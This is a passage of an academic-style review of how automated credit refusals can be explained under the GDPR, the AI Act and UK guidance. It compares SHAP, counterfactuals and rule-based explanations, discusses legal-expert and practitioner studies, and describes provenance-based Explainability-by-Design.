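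The order makes no difference here because the formula only adds up weighted inputs. For such models, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut that multiplies each input's weight by the applicant's difference from the average. For income, this gives (1,800 − 2,400) / 100 = −6.

The order matters when inputs interact. Suppose the lender also deducts six points from anyone who earns less than €2,000 and owes more than €5,500. The applicant now has 4 points. If debt comes after income, the deduction is counted under debt, which gets −8, while income gets −6. If income comes after debt, income gets −12 and debt −2. Against the same average applicant, SHAP averages over the orders and gives −9 for income, −5 for debt and −4 for time in the job. Splitting the deduction equally is sensible, but it is a convention, because nothing in the lender's model determines which of the two inputs caused it.

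Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up contributions in this way, only Shapley values have three properties:

- The attributions add up exactly to the difference between the expected output and the actual one.
- An input that is missing gets zero.
- If the model changes so that an input contributes more, or just as much, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall.

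SHAP is less settled than the proof suggests, because someone still has to choose the population that supplies the average and decide how to treat unknown inputs. Software usually assumes that inputs are independent, so it may run the model on implausible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. Exact calculation also becomes slow, since 20 inputs form more than a million groups, and most programs estimate the values.

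### Writing a rule for similar applicants

Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues published LORE, short for local rule-based explanations, in 2018. It works as follows:

1. Generate many invented applicants who resemble the real one, making sure that the model would approve some and refuse others.
2. Record the model's decision on each of them.
3. Fit a small decision tree to those decisions.
4. Follow the tree from the top to the applicant's own case. The conditions along the way form the rule.
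5. Look for a path that ends in approval and breaks as few of her conditions as possible. This gives a counterfactual as well.

For the invented lender, a correct rule would be "if income is below €2,000, debt is above €5,000 and time in the job is two years or less, refuse". An applicant exactly at the three limits would score 20 − 10 + 4 = 14 points, so anyone who meets all three conditions scores less than 14, because their income is lower and their debt is higher.

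Combining the three counterfactuals into a rule gives the wrong result. The rule would refuse anyone who earns less than €2,200, owes more than €4,000 and has been in their job for under four years. But someone who earns €2,100, owes €4,500 and has been in their job for three years has 18 points and gets the loan. The lender trades income off against debt, whereas each condition in a rule tests one input, so a rule can only approximate the lender's boundary in steps.

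A tree fitted to too few invented neighbours could easily produce the wrong rule. Mothilal and colleagues share Douglas's worry about explanations that only approximate the model, such as LIME, an older method that fits a simple weighted sum around one case. They think counterfactuals avoid this problem because the outcome comes directly from the model.

### What the applicant could do with each letter

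| Method | What the lender would write | Most useful for | What she would not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | With a monthly income of €2,200 you would have got the loan. | Planning the next application | That debt and time in the job also counted |
| Feature attribution | Compared with our average applicant, you lost 6 points for income, 4 for time in the job and 2 for debt. | Seeing all the criteria | How much change would have been enough |
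| Rule | We refuse people who earn under €2,000, owe over €5,000 and have been in their job for two years or less. | Comparing the lender's records with the facts | Whether she would get the loan if one condition no longer applied |

Suppose the lender's record is out of date and the applicant really owes €3,500. She should have had 18 − 7 + 4 = 15 points and got the loan. She wouldn't learn from the counterfactual about income that the lender had looked at her debt. The attributions list debt as the least important of three factors, so she might not check it. She would notice the error straight away from the rule, because she doesn't owe over €5,000. All three letters would be much better if they listed the data the lender used, which the Court requires anyway.

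The attributions are misleading here because they compare her with the average applicant, who is well above the threshold. Reducing her debt to the average would add only two points and leave her at 12. Debt therefore comes last in the list, even though correcting it would reverse the decision.

The counterfactual is clearly the best of the three for improving her chances, especially if she gets several. The rule is weaker because people who don't meet its conditions may still be refused. With a debt of €4,900, she would no longer meet them, but she would still be refused because she would have only 12.2 points.

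She may also want to challenge the use of time in the job as a criterion. Perhaps she changed jobs after several years of caring for a child, and thinks it unfair to lose points for that. She could spot the issue from the attribution of −4, but not from the letter about income. None of the methods would give her the lender's reason for using the criterion, or evidence that it predicts repayment. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) separates an explanation, which describes how a system reached a decision, from a justification, which shows that the decision was lawful and fair. The lender would have to write the justification itself, ideally before it started using the criterion.

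How much these explanations help the applicant depends on what happens when she contests the refusal. Wachter and colleagues point out that if an employee decides afresh and ignores the score, explaining the score won't affect the new decision. If the lender corrects her data and reruns the same model, she needs to know which data to correct.

US law has long favoured something close to a feature attribution. Lenders there must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 and 2023 that a model's complexity did not excuse a lender from giving those reasons. It withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the statutory duty remains.

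### Matching legal duties to properties of explanations

*How should AI decisions be explained?* (Fresz et al., 2024) derives requirements for explanations from several areas of European law. It concludes that each area calls for different properties and that current explanation methods fall short, particularly in correctness and in how well they convey their own uncertainty. No single letter in the table serves all the applicant's purposes, so the invented lender would do best to combine several types of explanation.

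Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues start from five technical properties, all of which an engineer can measure:

- Complexity is how hard the explanation is to understand, for example the number of conditions in a rule.
- Fidelity is how often the explanation predicts the same result as the model.
- Accuracy is how often it predicts the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid.
- Robustness means that similar people get similar explanations.
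- Homogeneity means that explanations are equally faithful for different groups, such as men and women.

Their five legal properties are matters of judgement. An explanation should contain what the applicable law requires (normativity) and serve its purpose for the person receiving it (purposefulness). It should also be truthful, intelligible and accessible. Truthfulness depends on the four technical properties other than complexity, and intelligibility depends mainly on complexity.

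They want a team to start with the law and the purpose, and to choose a method that fits both. The team then builds the explanation and checks it against the technical properties and the three remaining legal ones. It then returns to the law and starts again if something is missing. This order is useful because engineers tend to begin with whichever method their software already offers. A team that wrote down "help the applicant contest the refusal" as its purpose would see early that one sentence about income is not enough.

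They also state that the fidelity of a post-hoc explanation always remains below perfect. That is true of a tree fitted to invented neighbours, but not of every post-hoc explanation. The sentence about €2,200 is exactly right, but it is incomplete, and Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues require truthful information to be complete as well. Most of the trouble with counterfactuals comes from what they omit, and a fidelity score doesn't detect omissions.

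### A lender can choose the explanation that suits it

The lender decides which explanation to send, and its interests differ from the applicant's. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider this a decisive objection to post-hoc explanations in such cases. They don't object to an engineer using SHAP to debug a model, since everyone involved wants the right answer. But a bank explaining a refusal to someone who might sue has an incentive to choose the explanation that is hardest to contest, and it can do so without lying because many different explanations are defensible.

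Their experiments show how much explanations of the same decision can vary. On a standard German credit dataset with 20 inputs, a common type of black-box model allowed more than 100 different counterfactuals for every person. For one person and one model trained on income data, four attribution methods gave clearly different rankings. Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a collection of decision trees made the same prediction for 94% of cases, but their SHAP values could differ even for a person who got the same prediction from both. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had reached the same decision.

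Suppose the invented lender would rather not discuss time in the job. It can compare the applicant with recent starters who on average earn €1,900, owe €3,000, have been in their jobs for two years and score 17 points. Her attributions are now −1 for income, −6 for debt and 0 for time in the job, which correctly account for the difference between the group's 17 points and her 10. Time in the job, which she might have challenged, now appears to have played no part in the refusal, and debt has gone from least to most important, although neither her circumstances nor the lender's formula has changed.

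Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues accept that this is a risk, and cite work on "fair-washing" in which researchers produced explanations that looked fairer than the model they described.

Bordt and colleagues don't think inspections solve the problem. An examiner who can't query the model can't check the explanation. An examiner who can query it should ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women. Even with the source code and training data, the examiner could confirm that an explanation is consistent with the model but not that it is the right one, because several different explanations can be consistent with the same model.

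There are several possible replies:

- **The applicant can make some of the choices.** With DiCE she could decide which inputs may change, and the lender could be obliged to show one counterfactual for each. For three inputs that leaves little to hide. It works less well for complicated models: on a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues found no counterfactual that changed a single input for a collection of trees, although a linear model with similar accuracy had plenty.
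- **The lender can fix its settings in advance.** Bordt and colleagues object that there is often no uniquely reasonable reference group. But a fixed group doesn't need to be uniquely right to stop the lender from picking a new one for each awkward case. The lender could still choose a convenient group once, for everybody, so it should have to record its reasons and show them to the supervisory authority.
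- **An explanation that is useless to an examiner can still help the applicant.** She can't query the model. If she learns that the lender thinks she owes €6,000, she can prove it wrong, whatever the lender's motives were.

The last of these is the most convincing, but it only covers errors in the data. The two sides disagree less about discrimination than they seem to. Wachter and colleagues themselves expected large-scale statistics to be better than individual explanations at uncovering systematic bias. An explanation chosen by the lender is poor evidence that the lender treated someone fairly, and a court shouldn't accept it as such.

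A simple model removes much of the difficulty. Bordt and colleagues expect that large parts of their criticism would not apply to inherently interpretable models, although they knew of no research testing this where the parties' interests conflict. The example of the invented lender suggests that the applicant also needs to see the calculation itself. The formula is simple, but the lender could still mislead her by summarising it with SHAP and a convenient reference group. If the lender sent her the sum, 18 − 12 + 4 = 10 with 14 needed, it would have no explanation method or reference group to choose.

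### Whether people can use these explanations

Researchers have studied how to compute explanations far more than what people do with them. Lundberg and Lee's user studies tested whether SHAP values matched people's intuitions, but a loan applicant needs to act on those values. Mothilal and colleagues tested a program instead of people. They trained a very simple classifier on a handful of DiCE's counterfactuals, and it predicted the model's decisions on similar cases about as well as LIME did. This shows that the counterfactuals contain useful information, assuming people would draw the rational conclusions from it.

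In 2025, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues still listed the lack of user studies among the field's main problems. The same year, State and colleagues reported that the legal experts in their study found SHAP values and contrastive explanations hard to understand and lacking in information.

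## The Explanation Dialogues: legal experts judge four explanations

A bank's engineers can produce counterfactuals, feature attributions and rules with free software, but its lawyers have to decide whether the bank may rely on them. State and colleagues simulated that decision in a project called the Explanation Dialogues. They asked GDPR experts to act as internal legal consultants for a fictional EU bank that automatically refuses loans, and to review its explanations.

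### The bank, its customers and the four explanations

The bank's model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The researchers trained it on the South German Credit data, 1,000 loans from 1973 to 1975 with 20 inputs each. They updated the data by changing Deutsche marks to euros and telephones to electric cars. The model correctly classified 81.5% of the loans held back for testing, but a bank that approved everybody would have been right about 70% of the time, because 70% of the loans in the data were good.

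The experts judged two loan refusals, one for a customer who really was a bad risk and one for a customer the model had wrongly classed as a bad risk. A real bank could hardly set up this comparison. In *A Legal and Technical Assessment of the Rights to Information*, a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, Bringas Colmenarejo (2025) explains that a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The researchers knew who had repaid because their data came from loans that a bank had granted.

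The correctly refused customer was 32, unemployed and renting, had less than €100 in savings and no checking account, and wanted €1,282 for furniture. The model gave this customer a risk score of 0.68, and the bank refused anyone who scored 0.5 or more. The researchers prepared four explanations:

- Global SHAP was a chart that ranked the inputs by their average influence on the model. The checking account came first, followed by the length of the loan and the savings account.
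- Local SHAP was a pair of charts, one for "good credit" and one for "bad credit". They broke down how the customer's data had moved the score away from the average, for example from 0.3 to 0.68 for bad credit.
- DiCE was a table of all 20 inputs with two altered versions of the customer whom the model would have approved. Both had an overdrawn checking account. One also had at least three dependants, and the other had a guarantor.
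- LORE was a rule with five conditions for refusal, such as "checking_account <= 0.16", and a second rule according to which a value above 0.50 would have been enough for approval.

Each explanation came with a short text about its method. Every expert saw global SHAP and two of the three local explanations, chosen at random, for both customers, which made six explanations per person. State and colleagues dropped a fifth method that had been in the project's 2023 plan.

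After each explanation, the experts rated how well they understood the decision and how far they agreed that the explanation was clear to an average person, gave sufficient reasons, let the customer contest the decision, and let the customer check that it was lawful and fair. They also wrote comments. The researchers contacted about thirty experts, received nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews of about 30 minutes each.

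### The verdicts

| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Did they understand the decision? | Could the customer contest it? | Could the customer check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | Some not at all, others with gaps | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Mostly, to varying degrees | Evenly split | Clearly not |
| DiCE | 6 | Yes, with questions left | Yes, by a small majority | No |
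| LORE | 4 | Anything from "not at all" to "very well" | Half said no, half were undecided | Opinions varied |

These numbers are very small, and the researchers pooled the answers about both customers, so each person counts twice. A single expert could probably have reversed the small majority for DiCE. The researchers treat the results as an illustration of how legal experts reason and do not claim that any of the four methods complies with the GDPR.

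Global SHAP did worst, understandably, because it ranks what matters on average and the experts wanted facts about the particular customer's case. One expert also called the chart misleading, because moving money from a savings account to a checking account does not improve anyone's chance of getting a loan. That may be how this model works, though, since it relies more on the checking account than on savings. The expert seems to have judged the explanation by how a sensible bank would behave, but a faithful explanation of a badly designed model should look odd.

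The experts were lukewarm about local SHAP. One called it "somewhat useful" and another "too difficult for me". According to State and colleagues, red in the charts marks inputs that raised the score and blue those that lowered it. Yet Bringas Colmenarejo, who helped run the study, writes that readers cannot tell from these charts whether an input's influence was positive or negative. Bank customers would probably find the charts at least as hard to read as the experts did.

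This does not make SHAP inaccurate. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) scores explanation methods from 1 to 5 on several properties and weights the scores by how strongly the AI Act requires each one. SHAP scores among the best for faithfulness under Article 86. Decision trees and Anchors, a method that looks for conditions sufficient to produce a result, score better on complexity. A lender that read only the faithfulness scores would choose a method that many of the lawyers struggled with.

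The experts liked that DiCE showed a value for every input, and one pointed out that customers could check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. A bank can provide this benefit with any explanation by attaching the list of data. The experts were less sure about the counterfactuals. Advising an unemployed person to acquire three dependants and an overdraft doesn't help them, and the researchers could have used DiCE to rule out such changes.

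One expert thought DiCE was "great to make a customer happy" but no use for assessing discrimination. The expert was right that the table could not settle whether the model discriminated. It listed the customer's age, whether the customer was foreign, and an input that mixes sex with marital status, all of which a lawyer would want to know about. But neither counterfactual changed any of them, and Wachter and colleagues' law school experiment showed that an input can affect a model's output even when a counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

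The experts disagreed most about LORE. One found it clearer than the other explanations, while another thought it too difficult for an ordinary bank customer. Its numbers appear to be positions on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bank would have to translate "above 0.50" into an account balance. The experts also wanted to know what would happen if something other than the checking account changed.

### Whether these explanations help anyone contest a refusal

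Some of the experts doubted that a counterfactual is the right kind of information for contesting a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) support this doubt in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They distinguish recourse, where people accept a refusal and want to know what to change, from contesting, where people believe the refusal was wrong. They argue that counterfactuals and similar explanations can at best show that the model is wrong about someone similar.

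For example, one of the LORE rule's conditions for refusal was that the loan was small ("amount <= 0.06"). The customer might object that a small loan is safer than a large one, so the model must be faulty. Even if that is true, it shows only that the model misjudges some people who ask for small loans. The bank can reply that this customer was unemployed and had no checking account.

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, three kinds of evidence should persuade a lender to reverse a refusal by its own standards:

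- The lender's data about the customer are wrong, and the correct data would lead to approval.
- Other models that are just as well supported would have approved the customer.
- The lender ignored a fact about the customer that outweighs everything it did consider.

Of the three, the DiCE table helps only with wrong data. A bank could easily invite customers to report facts it had missed, without using any explanation method. Training and comparing several models for each refusal would be much more work for the bank.

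Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out objections to the lender's standards themselves, which the lawyers found hardest to assess. A customer who considers a criterion unlawful needs to know why the lender uses it, which no chart or rule shows. Two interviewees therefore asked for a justification in addition to an explanation.

Some of the experts also challenged the study's premise that people must understand a decision before they can contest it. One wrote that customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation, because they would at least know where to ask further questions. An interviewee cared more about whether the bank had an efficient complaints procedure than about whether anyone understood its rules. They have a point, since Article 22 does not require applicants to give good reasons before a human looks at their file, but applicants who understand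 nothing about the decision depend entirely on that person's goodwill.

### Preferences that hardly depended on the outcome

When comparing the explanations, the experts preferred local ones to global ones because they found the local ones clearer and more intuitive. Only one expert named a favourite method, counterfactuals. In the interviews, two wanted both local and global explanations, and one of them suggested showing the global explanation first.

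The experts asked for plain text with every local method. They wanted a narrative beside the DiCE table, natural language instead of LORE's conditions, and a written explanation in place of the SHAP charts. All six interviewees commented on format, and most favoured text combined with pictures. They also wanted to know how the method itself worked and how the bank had picked the counterfactuals it showed. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes one answer, "explanation cards" that accompany such explanations, with worked examples for counterfactuals in loan decisions and SHAP in medical diagnosis.

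The experts judged explanations that were close to raw software output. The DiCE table contained labels such as "duration_emplyment" and "liable_persons", along with numeric codes for every category. One interviewee called the explanations "a very good intermediate level before the final product". The experts would probably have found them clearer in a decent letter or app. Better presentation would not have changed their verdict on global SHAP, because that explanation describes the average case and contains no facts about the individual customer.

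The experts also had to guess what an "average individual" would understand, and one interviewee doubted that such a person exists. When lawyers find a chart difficult, that is good evidence only about lawyers. Most bank customers would probably find it difficult too, but a customer who has managed an overdraft for years may follow a rule about account balances more easily than a law professor does. Bringas Colmenarejo recommends a follow-up study with ordinary people.

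The experts saw no noticeable difference between cases where the model had refused the customer correctly and cases where it had done so by mistake. Most were also indifferent to whether a decision was favourable. One said it was "a matter of model, not the result", although another admitted they would ask for less after an approval.

This is a reasonable view of the law, because a bank cannot owe better explanations to the people it refused by mistake when it does not know who they are. A less comforting possibility is that the experts were indifferent because the explanations gave no sign that a refusal was mistaken. The researchers could have tested this by asking the experts to guess which of the two customers would have repaid, but they did not.

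### A narrow question about conflicts of interest

In the questionnaire, the experts agreed that the explanations posed no conflict with the bank's interests and rights, such as intellectual property. This does not establish that they saw no conflict of interest between the bank and its customers, since they could agree and still think the bank had chosen a misleading explanation. They were also playing the bank's consultants, and the researchers had told them that its explanations were truthful.

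State and colleagues assumed an honest bank because they thought a dishonest one would have kept the experts from judging the explanations on their merits. That is a fair choice, but the study therefore provides little evidence about Bordt and colleagues' objection that a lender will pick whichever explanation is hardest to contest. In the questionnaire, a few lawyers were not worried that these explanations would give away trade secrets.

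In the interviews, which allowed broader answers, the experts disagreed about whether there was a conflict. One saw "conflicts in many dimensions", and another stressed that the customer is the weaker party, but slightly more saw no conflict. Some thought that a simple, well-framed explanation could prevent disputes, or that a bank could turn a legal burden into a selling point by advertising its openness. One called the intellectual property argument "very instrumental" and noted that the law already offers ways to protect such rights.

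### The themes from the interviews

To analyse the answers, the researchers used grounded theory, a method in which they start without fixed categories and build them from what people say. Two researchers, one with a legal and one with a technical background, separately labelled each statement and grouped the labels into themes. Then they compared their results and agreed on the main ones. For the interviews they arrived at three:

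- Presented explanations: whether the four explanations were understandable and whether they contained enough information.
- Validity: the standard an explanation has to meet. One half concerns the relationship between bank and customer, with their rights and duties, the risks and possible oversight. The other half concerns how the bank should explain, including the method, the format, the audience, the justification and the context.
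- High-level topics: the need for several disciplines, the need for a team that includes customers, and the question of what an explanation is for.

This hierarchy shows which themes came up, but a theme's position in it does not indicate how many people raised it. All six interviewees discussed format, and four discussed the audience. Independent oversight has its own branch although only one person mentioned it. Only one person argued strongly for layered explanations, in which a short answer leads to more detail.

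State and colleagues report that the interviews confirmed the questionnaire's finding that the explanations were hard to understand and incomplete, but this confirmation is also weaker than it looks. The interviewers had shown participants slides of their preliminary conclusions and asked them to discuss these, and only three of the six commented on the point. The researchers acknowledge that their triangulation (the use of several data sources) was of a kind that mainly serves to confirm results, and that some of their questions were leading.

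### Recommendations for developers

State and colleagues draw five groups of recommendations from the study:

1. Combine global and local explanations, and text and graphics. Use simple language, avoid mathematics, and use colour and bold type as aids. Consider layers, interaction and a conversational style, as well as other contrastive methods.
2. Make the explanation accessible, with translations, an audio version and support for visually impaired people. Make sure that customers know where to find it.
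3. Add background knowledge and the reasons and motives behind the decision.
4. Take technical risks into account. Someone might use explanations to reverse-engineer the model, and an explanation might be unfaithful or unstable.
5. Find out what the people receiving the explanation need, through user studies and by involving them in the design.

The third recommendation is the best supported, because the experts found reasons missing from all the explanations, and no interface would have supplied them. In 2021, Huynh and colleagues, a team of researchers and regulators, had already taken a broader view of what explanations should contain, with 13 categories covering matters such as how an organisation collected the data.

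There is less evidence for conversation. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) tested it on people who are not AI experts. In one group, which discussed SHAP explanations with an AI model, accuracy in choosing between models rose from 48% to 60%, and people also felt they understood more. But scores varied widely within the group, and choosing a model is a different task from contesting a loan refusal. A bank using conversational explanations would also have to keep a record of everything the chatbot told each customer.

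The study did not do what the fifth recommendation describes, because the experts received four finished explanations and could not change them. At the end of each case, the researchers asked the experts how they would combine the explanations if free to do so, and their answers differed. One expert wanted only a few methods, to keep the explanation readable. Another wanted as much information as possible, a third wanted to add documentation, and a fourth wanted only text and local explanations. The study left these differences unresolved, whereas in a codesign project the group would have had to work through them, build a version and try it.

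No one used the explanations, either. The researchers asked the nine experts whether a customer could contest the decision, but they could also have asked each expert to write an objection on the customer's behalf. That would have shown which explanations produce usable arguments.

### Open legal points

State and colleagues also list legal questions that the study raised or left open. The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, which came after the experts gave their answers, has settled some of these questions.

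The researchers conclude that to contest a decision, people need to know how the model works and why it reached that decision, so an explanation that doesn't make this clear is probably inappropriate. The Court has since interpreted Article 15 in much the same way.

The experts thought that an approved customer is entitled to as much information as a refused one, because the approved customer may also want to check that the decision was lawful and accurate. Article 86 of the AI Act, by contrast, covers only people who consider that a decision has harmed them.

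The legal experts accept that trade secrets can limit an explanation if the limit is justified and the right to contest survives. The Court has since left it to an authority or a court to decide whether such a limit is justified.

The researchers think no single explanation format suits every case. They fear that a standard solution would end up like cookie banners, which were supposed to give people control but nudged them instead.

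The Article 29 Working Party's recommendations do not make clear which technical methods would satisfy them. The study offers suggestions but no test for compliance.

A decision may rest on a contract, on consent or on a specific law, and this relationship between the parties affects which other rules apply. The study covered only the GDPR, so the experts did not consider consumer credit law in any depth.

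Bringas Colmenarejo's thesis goes further than the joint study on what an explanation must contain. It concludes that the explanations fell below the GDPR's minimum and calls such output "raw material" from which a controller can write a proper explanation. The minimum includes the factors and their overall weight, the method and rules for calculating the score, the customer's characteristics used as the main criteria, and the specific reasons for the result. The thesis includes the changes that would have led to a different decision only in a longer list of optional extras.

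The Court took a different view, accepting that such changes might be enough to make an explanation clear. The thesis came out in October 2025 but still treats the judgment as pending. Its list remains useful because it names what a counterfactual omits. A lender that supplied everything in the minimum plus one counterfactual would be in a strong position under either reading.

### Eight practitioners on the AI Act

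Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, put similar questions to people who have to make explanations work in organisations. They contacted 50 candidates and interviewed eight, all based in Europe, between December 2024 and March 2025. One was a legal expert at a university. The others were two consultants, a data engineer, the head of an AI training company, a software account executive and two researchers who study language technology and explainable AI.

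The two groups agreed on several points. The practitioners also thought an explanation must suit its audience, and one described SHAP as too technical for most end users. They wanted research on what users need, and they wanted hybrid approaches that combine accurate models with simpler explanations.

However, the lawyers in State and colleagues' study criticised the explanations they were shown, while the practitioners, who saw none, mostly criticised the law. The practitioners complained that the AI Act does not define what counts as transparent, and asked for clearer standards, rules for individual sectors and regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings where companies can test a system). They also said that many organisations lack the staff to use explanation tools properly.

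The practitioners worried about companies adopting "easy but ineffective solutions to meet vague legal requirements." This is the main contrast with the Explanation Dialogues, where the lawyers saw little conflict between bank and customer. Several of the practitioners advise companies for a living, and they were not playing an honest bank's consultant, so they are probably better judges of whether companies will look for the cheapest way to comply.

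The interviews are otherwise weak evidence. The interview guide included questions about which of the Act's explainability requirements participants found unclear and whether those requirements conflict with priorities such as system performance, so it is unsurprising that vagueness and a loss of accuracy emerged as themes. Two participants called the loss of accuracy a basic trade-off, but Rudin disputes this for data like those in a loan file. Dhaini and colleagues report that the later interviews produced no new themes, but eight people in such different jobs can hardly have covered the whole subject.

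The interviews also concern a different reader, the organisation using the system. The guide covered Article 15 of the AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Articles 13 and 14, on whether that organisation can interpret and oversee the system. In the loan example, the readers would be the bank's employees, who can attend training and ask the supplier questions. The guide did not mention Article 86, which gives the refused customer a right to an explanation.

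## Explainability-by-Design: building explanations from legal requirements

The experts in the Explanation Dialogues judged explanations that engineers had already produced. In an earlier British project, lawyers were involved before the explanations were built. Over three months, computer scientists at King's College London and lawyers at the University of Southampton met with the ICO and asked what people might want to know about a loan decision, which laws supported each question, and what a lender's software would have to record to answer it. *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2020; journal publication 2021) describes the project.

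The fictional lender offers short-term unsecured loans. A machine-learning model estimates the probability that an applicant won't repay. The software refuses anyone above 50%, approves anyone below 20%, and sends everyone in between to a loan officer, whom the team simulated.

### Thirteen kinds of question

In two workshops with ICO experts, the team collected questions people might ask about the lender's decisions and grouped them into 13 categories. For each category, they identified the audience, gave a legal rationale and wrote sample answers. They then worked out which data the software would have to store to produce those answers. The first eight categories in the table concern the individual applicant, and the other five concern the lender as an institution.

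| Category | Typical question | In the demonstrator? |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Did software alone make the decision? | Yes |
| Data inclusion | What types of data did you use? | Yes |
| Data exclusion | Which data did you ignore? | Yes |
| Data source | Where did you get these data about me? | Yes |
| Data accuracy | Are the data correct? | Yes |
| Data currency | Are the data up to date? | Yes |
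| Profile-related fairness | Did you treat me like others with the same profile? | No |
| Discrimination-related fairness | Did you refuse me because of my gender? | No |
| Performance | Is the system accurate enough? | Yes |
| Responsibility | Who decided which data to use? | Yes |
| Process | How do you choose the threshold? | No |
| Systemic discrimination or bias | Has anyone reviewed past applications for equality? | No |
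| Ongoing monitoring | When did you last check the system? | No |

The legal reason for the automation category is that the answer helps determine whether Article 22 applies. The answer also helps the lender show that it processes data fairly and check whether it has given the applicant enough information under Articles 13 to 15.

The team left out the three categories on fairness and bias because experts do not agree on how to define them. They also left out process and ongoing monitoring because the answers come from human work outside the software, such as a meeting at which managers set the threshold. A real lender could fill that gap by filing its minutes. The lack of fairness and bias explanations is more serious, because the ICO advises organisations to explain to people that a decision did not discriminate against them on grounds that the UK's Equality Act protects, and the demonstrator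 could not produce that explanation.

Most of the 13 categories concern the data and the people involved in the decision. None covers why the lender refused, which is probably the first question a refused applicant would ask.

### What a provenance record contains

The demonstrator generates its answers from the decision's provenance, a record of the data, people, organisations and software that contributed to it. The record follows PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard. It describes entities, such as an application, a credit score or a trained model; activities, such as classifying an application; and agents, the people, organisations or programs responsible. Links between them show, for example, that a recommendation came from certain inputs.

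Application 48 in the demonstrator comes from a plant operator in Arizona who earns $90,000 a year, rents a home and wants to borrow $35,000 to consolidate debts. The record contains a credit history from 28 June 2019 and a credit score from 30 June, along with the name of the organisation that supplied each. On 3 July the software turned this information into inputs for the model, which estimated a 35% risk of non-payment and recommended approval. Because 35% lies between the two thresholds, the application went to officer 112, who refused it.

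With this record, the lender can tell the applicant at once who made the decision and the source and age of the data. It can also explain that the model did not use the applicant's partial postcode, which appears in the application but not among the model's inputs. But the officer had the whole application, including the postcode, and the record cannot show what the officer paid attention to.

The record also gives no reason for the refusal. It identifies the officer and the lender's review policy, and shows that the officer overruled the software. The applicant would want to know why, and the lender could answer only if its software made officers write down their reasons. This matters under Article 86 of the AI Act, which covers decisions that people make with the help of high-risk AI systems.

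Huynh and colleagues leave open whether software could determine if a human's involvement was meaningful. The timestamps in the record would help a little. The assessment of application 48 took less than half a second because the officer was simulated. If officers at a real bank spent three seconds on each application, the bank would have trouble persuading a court that they had reviewed it.

### From a demonstrator to a method

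The team continued with a project called PLEAD, and Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, describe the general method that came out of it. They tried it on credit card applications, with a credit agency, and on the allocation of school places, with a local education authority. King's College London's *Provenance-based Explanations for Automated Decisions*, a public website, presents both scenarios alongside the original loan. The method has three phases:

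1. **Requirement analysis.** A domain expert, often a lawyer, studies the laws and business needs that apply and lists every explanation the system must give. Each entry states the minimum content and includes a model sentence.
2. **Technical design.** A data engineer decides what the system must record, writes queries that find the relevant facts, writes templates for the sentences and sets up the software that produces them.
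3. **Validation.** The people who run or use the system check whether the explanations suit their audience and serve their purpose.

*A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design* (Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, 2022) covers the first phase, in which a "legal engineer" works between the compliance team and the engineers. The legal engineer classifies each requirement by its source, timing, trigger, content, scope, purpose and recipient, by whether someone has to ask for the explanation, and by whether it is mandatory. For example, the GDPR's phrase "the logic involved" might become a requirement to tell people whether a particular item of data contributed to the decision.

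Turning such a phrase into a requirement means interpreting the law, and the legal engineer can get it wrong. The sample texts for a fictional loan applicant, Alex, include a statement that the bank uses a solely automated system. But in the same scenario the bank sends borderline applications to an officer, so the statement would be false for some applicants. Tsakalakis and colleagues also give the weights of a credit model as an example of information for internal use only, although their own list of what a data subject might receive includes key weights. Since the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a lender can no longer decide alone to withhold such weights.

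Some of the requirements came from guidance that the ICO had developed with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Drawing on the regulator's advice, Tsakalakis and colleagues list six things that an explanation under Article 22 should contain at minimum:

- the information that the organisation took into account
- the rationale for the decision
- the key points on which it turned
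- any alternatives and why the organisation rejected them
- how to ask for a review
- how to appeal, and on what grounds

The ICO's guidance on explaining AI decisions in turn cites the team's work as an example of how to explain what happens to data before they reach a model. The guidance is advice, not law, and its legal chapter predates the UK's own rules on automated decisions. A British lender can still use the practical advice but should check every requirement against the new rules.

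The law has also changed for EU lenders, and a team that began with the GDPR alone would have missed the change. Tsakalakis and colleagues point to the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, under which national rules apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for human intervention and for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks.

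### One refusal, from log entry to sentence

In the credit card scenario, a bank uses a credit agency's report and refuses an application. The explanation software runs alongside the bank's own system and takes the refusal through five steps:

1. **Log entry.** When the bank's system makes the decision, it sends the explanation software the relevant data. These include record 960, which concerns the applicant's salary, and record 956, which concerns a late payment.
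2. **Provenance trace.** When someone asks for an explanation, the software puts the logged data into prepared patterns. A simple pattern might be "this electoral record came from this data provider", with blanks for the record and the provider. The completed patterns join up into one network that leads from the decision back to its sources.
3. **Query.** A search starts at the decision, follows the links backwards and collects every credit record that it reaches.
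4. **Explanation plan.** The plan is a sentence in grammatical parts. It fixes the verb and the tense, and leaves a blank for the list of records. A dictionary turns the system's labels into ordinary words, and writes "your" for the applicant or "their" for bank staff.
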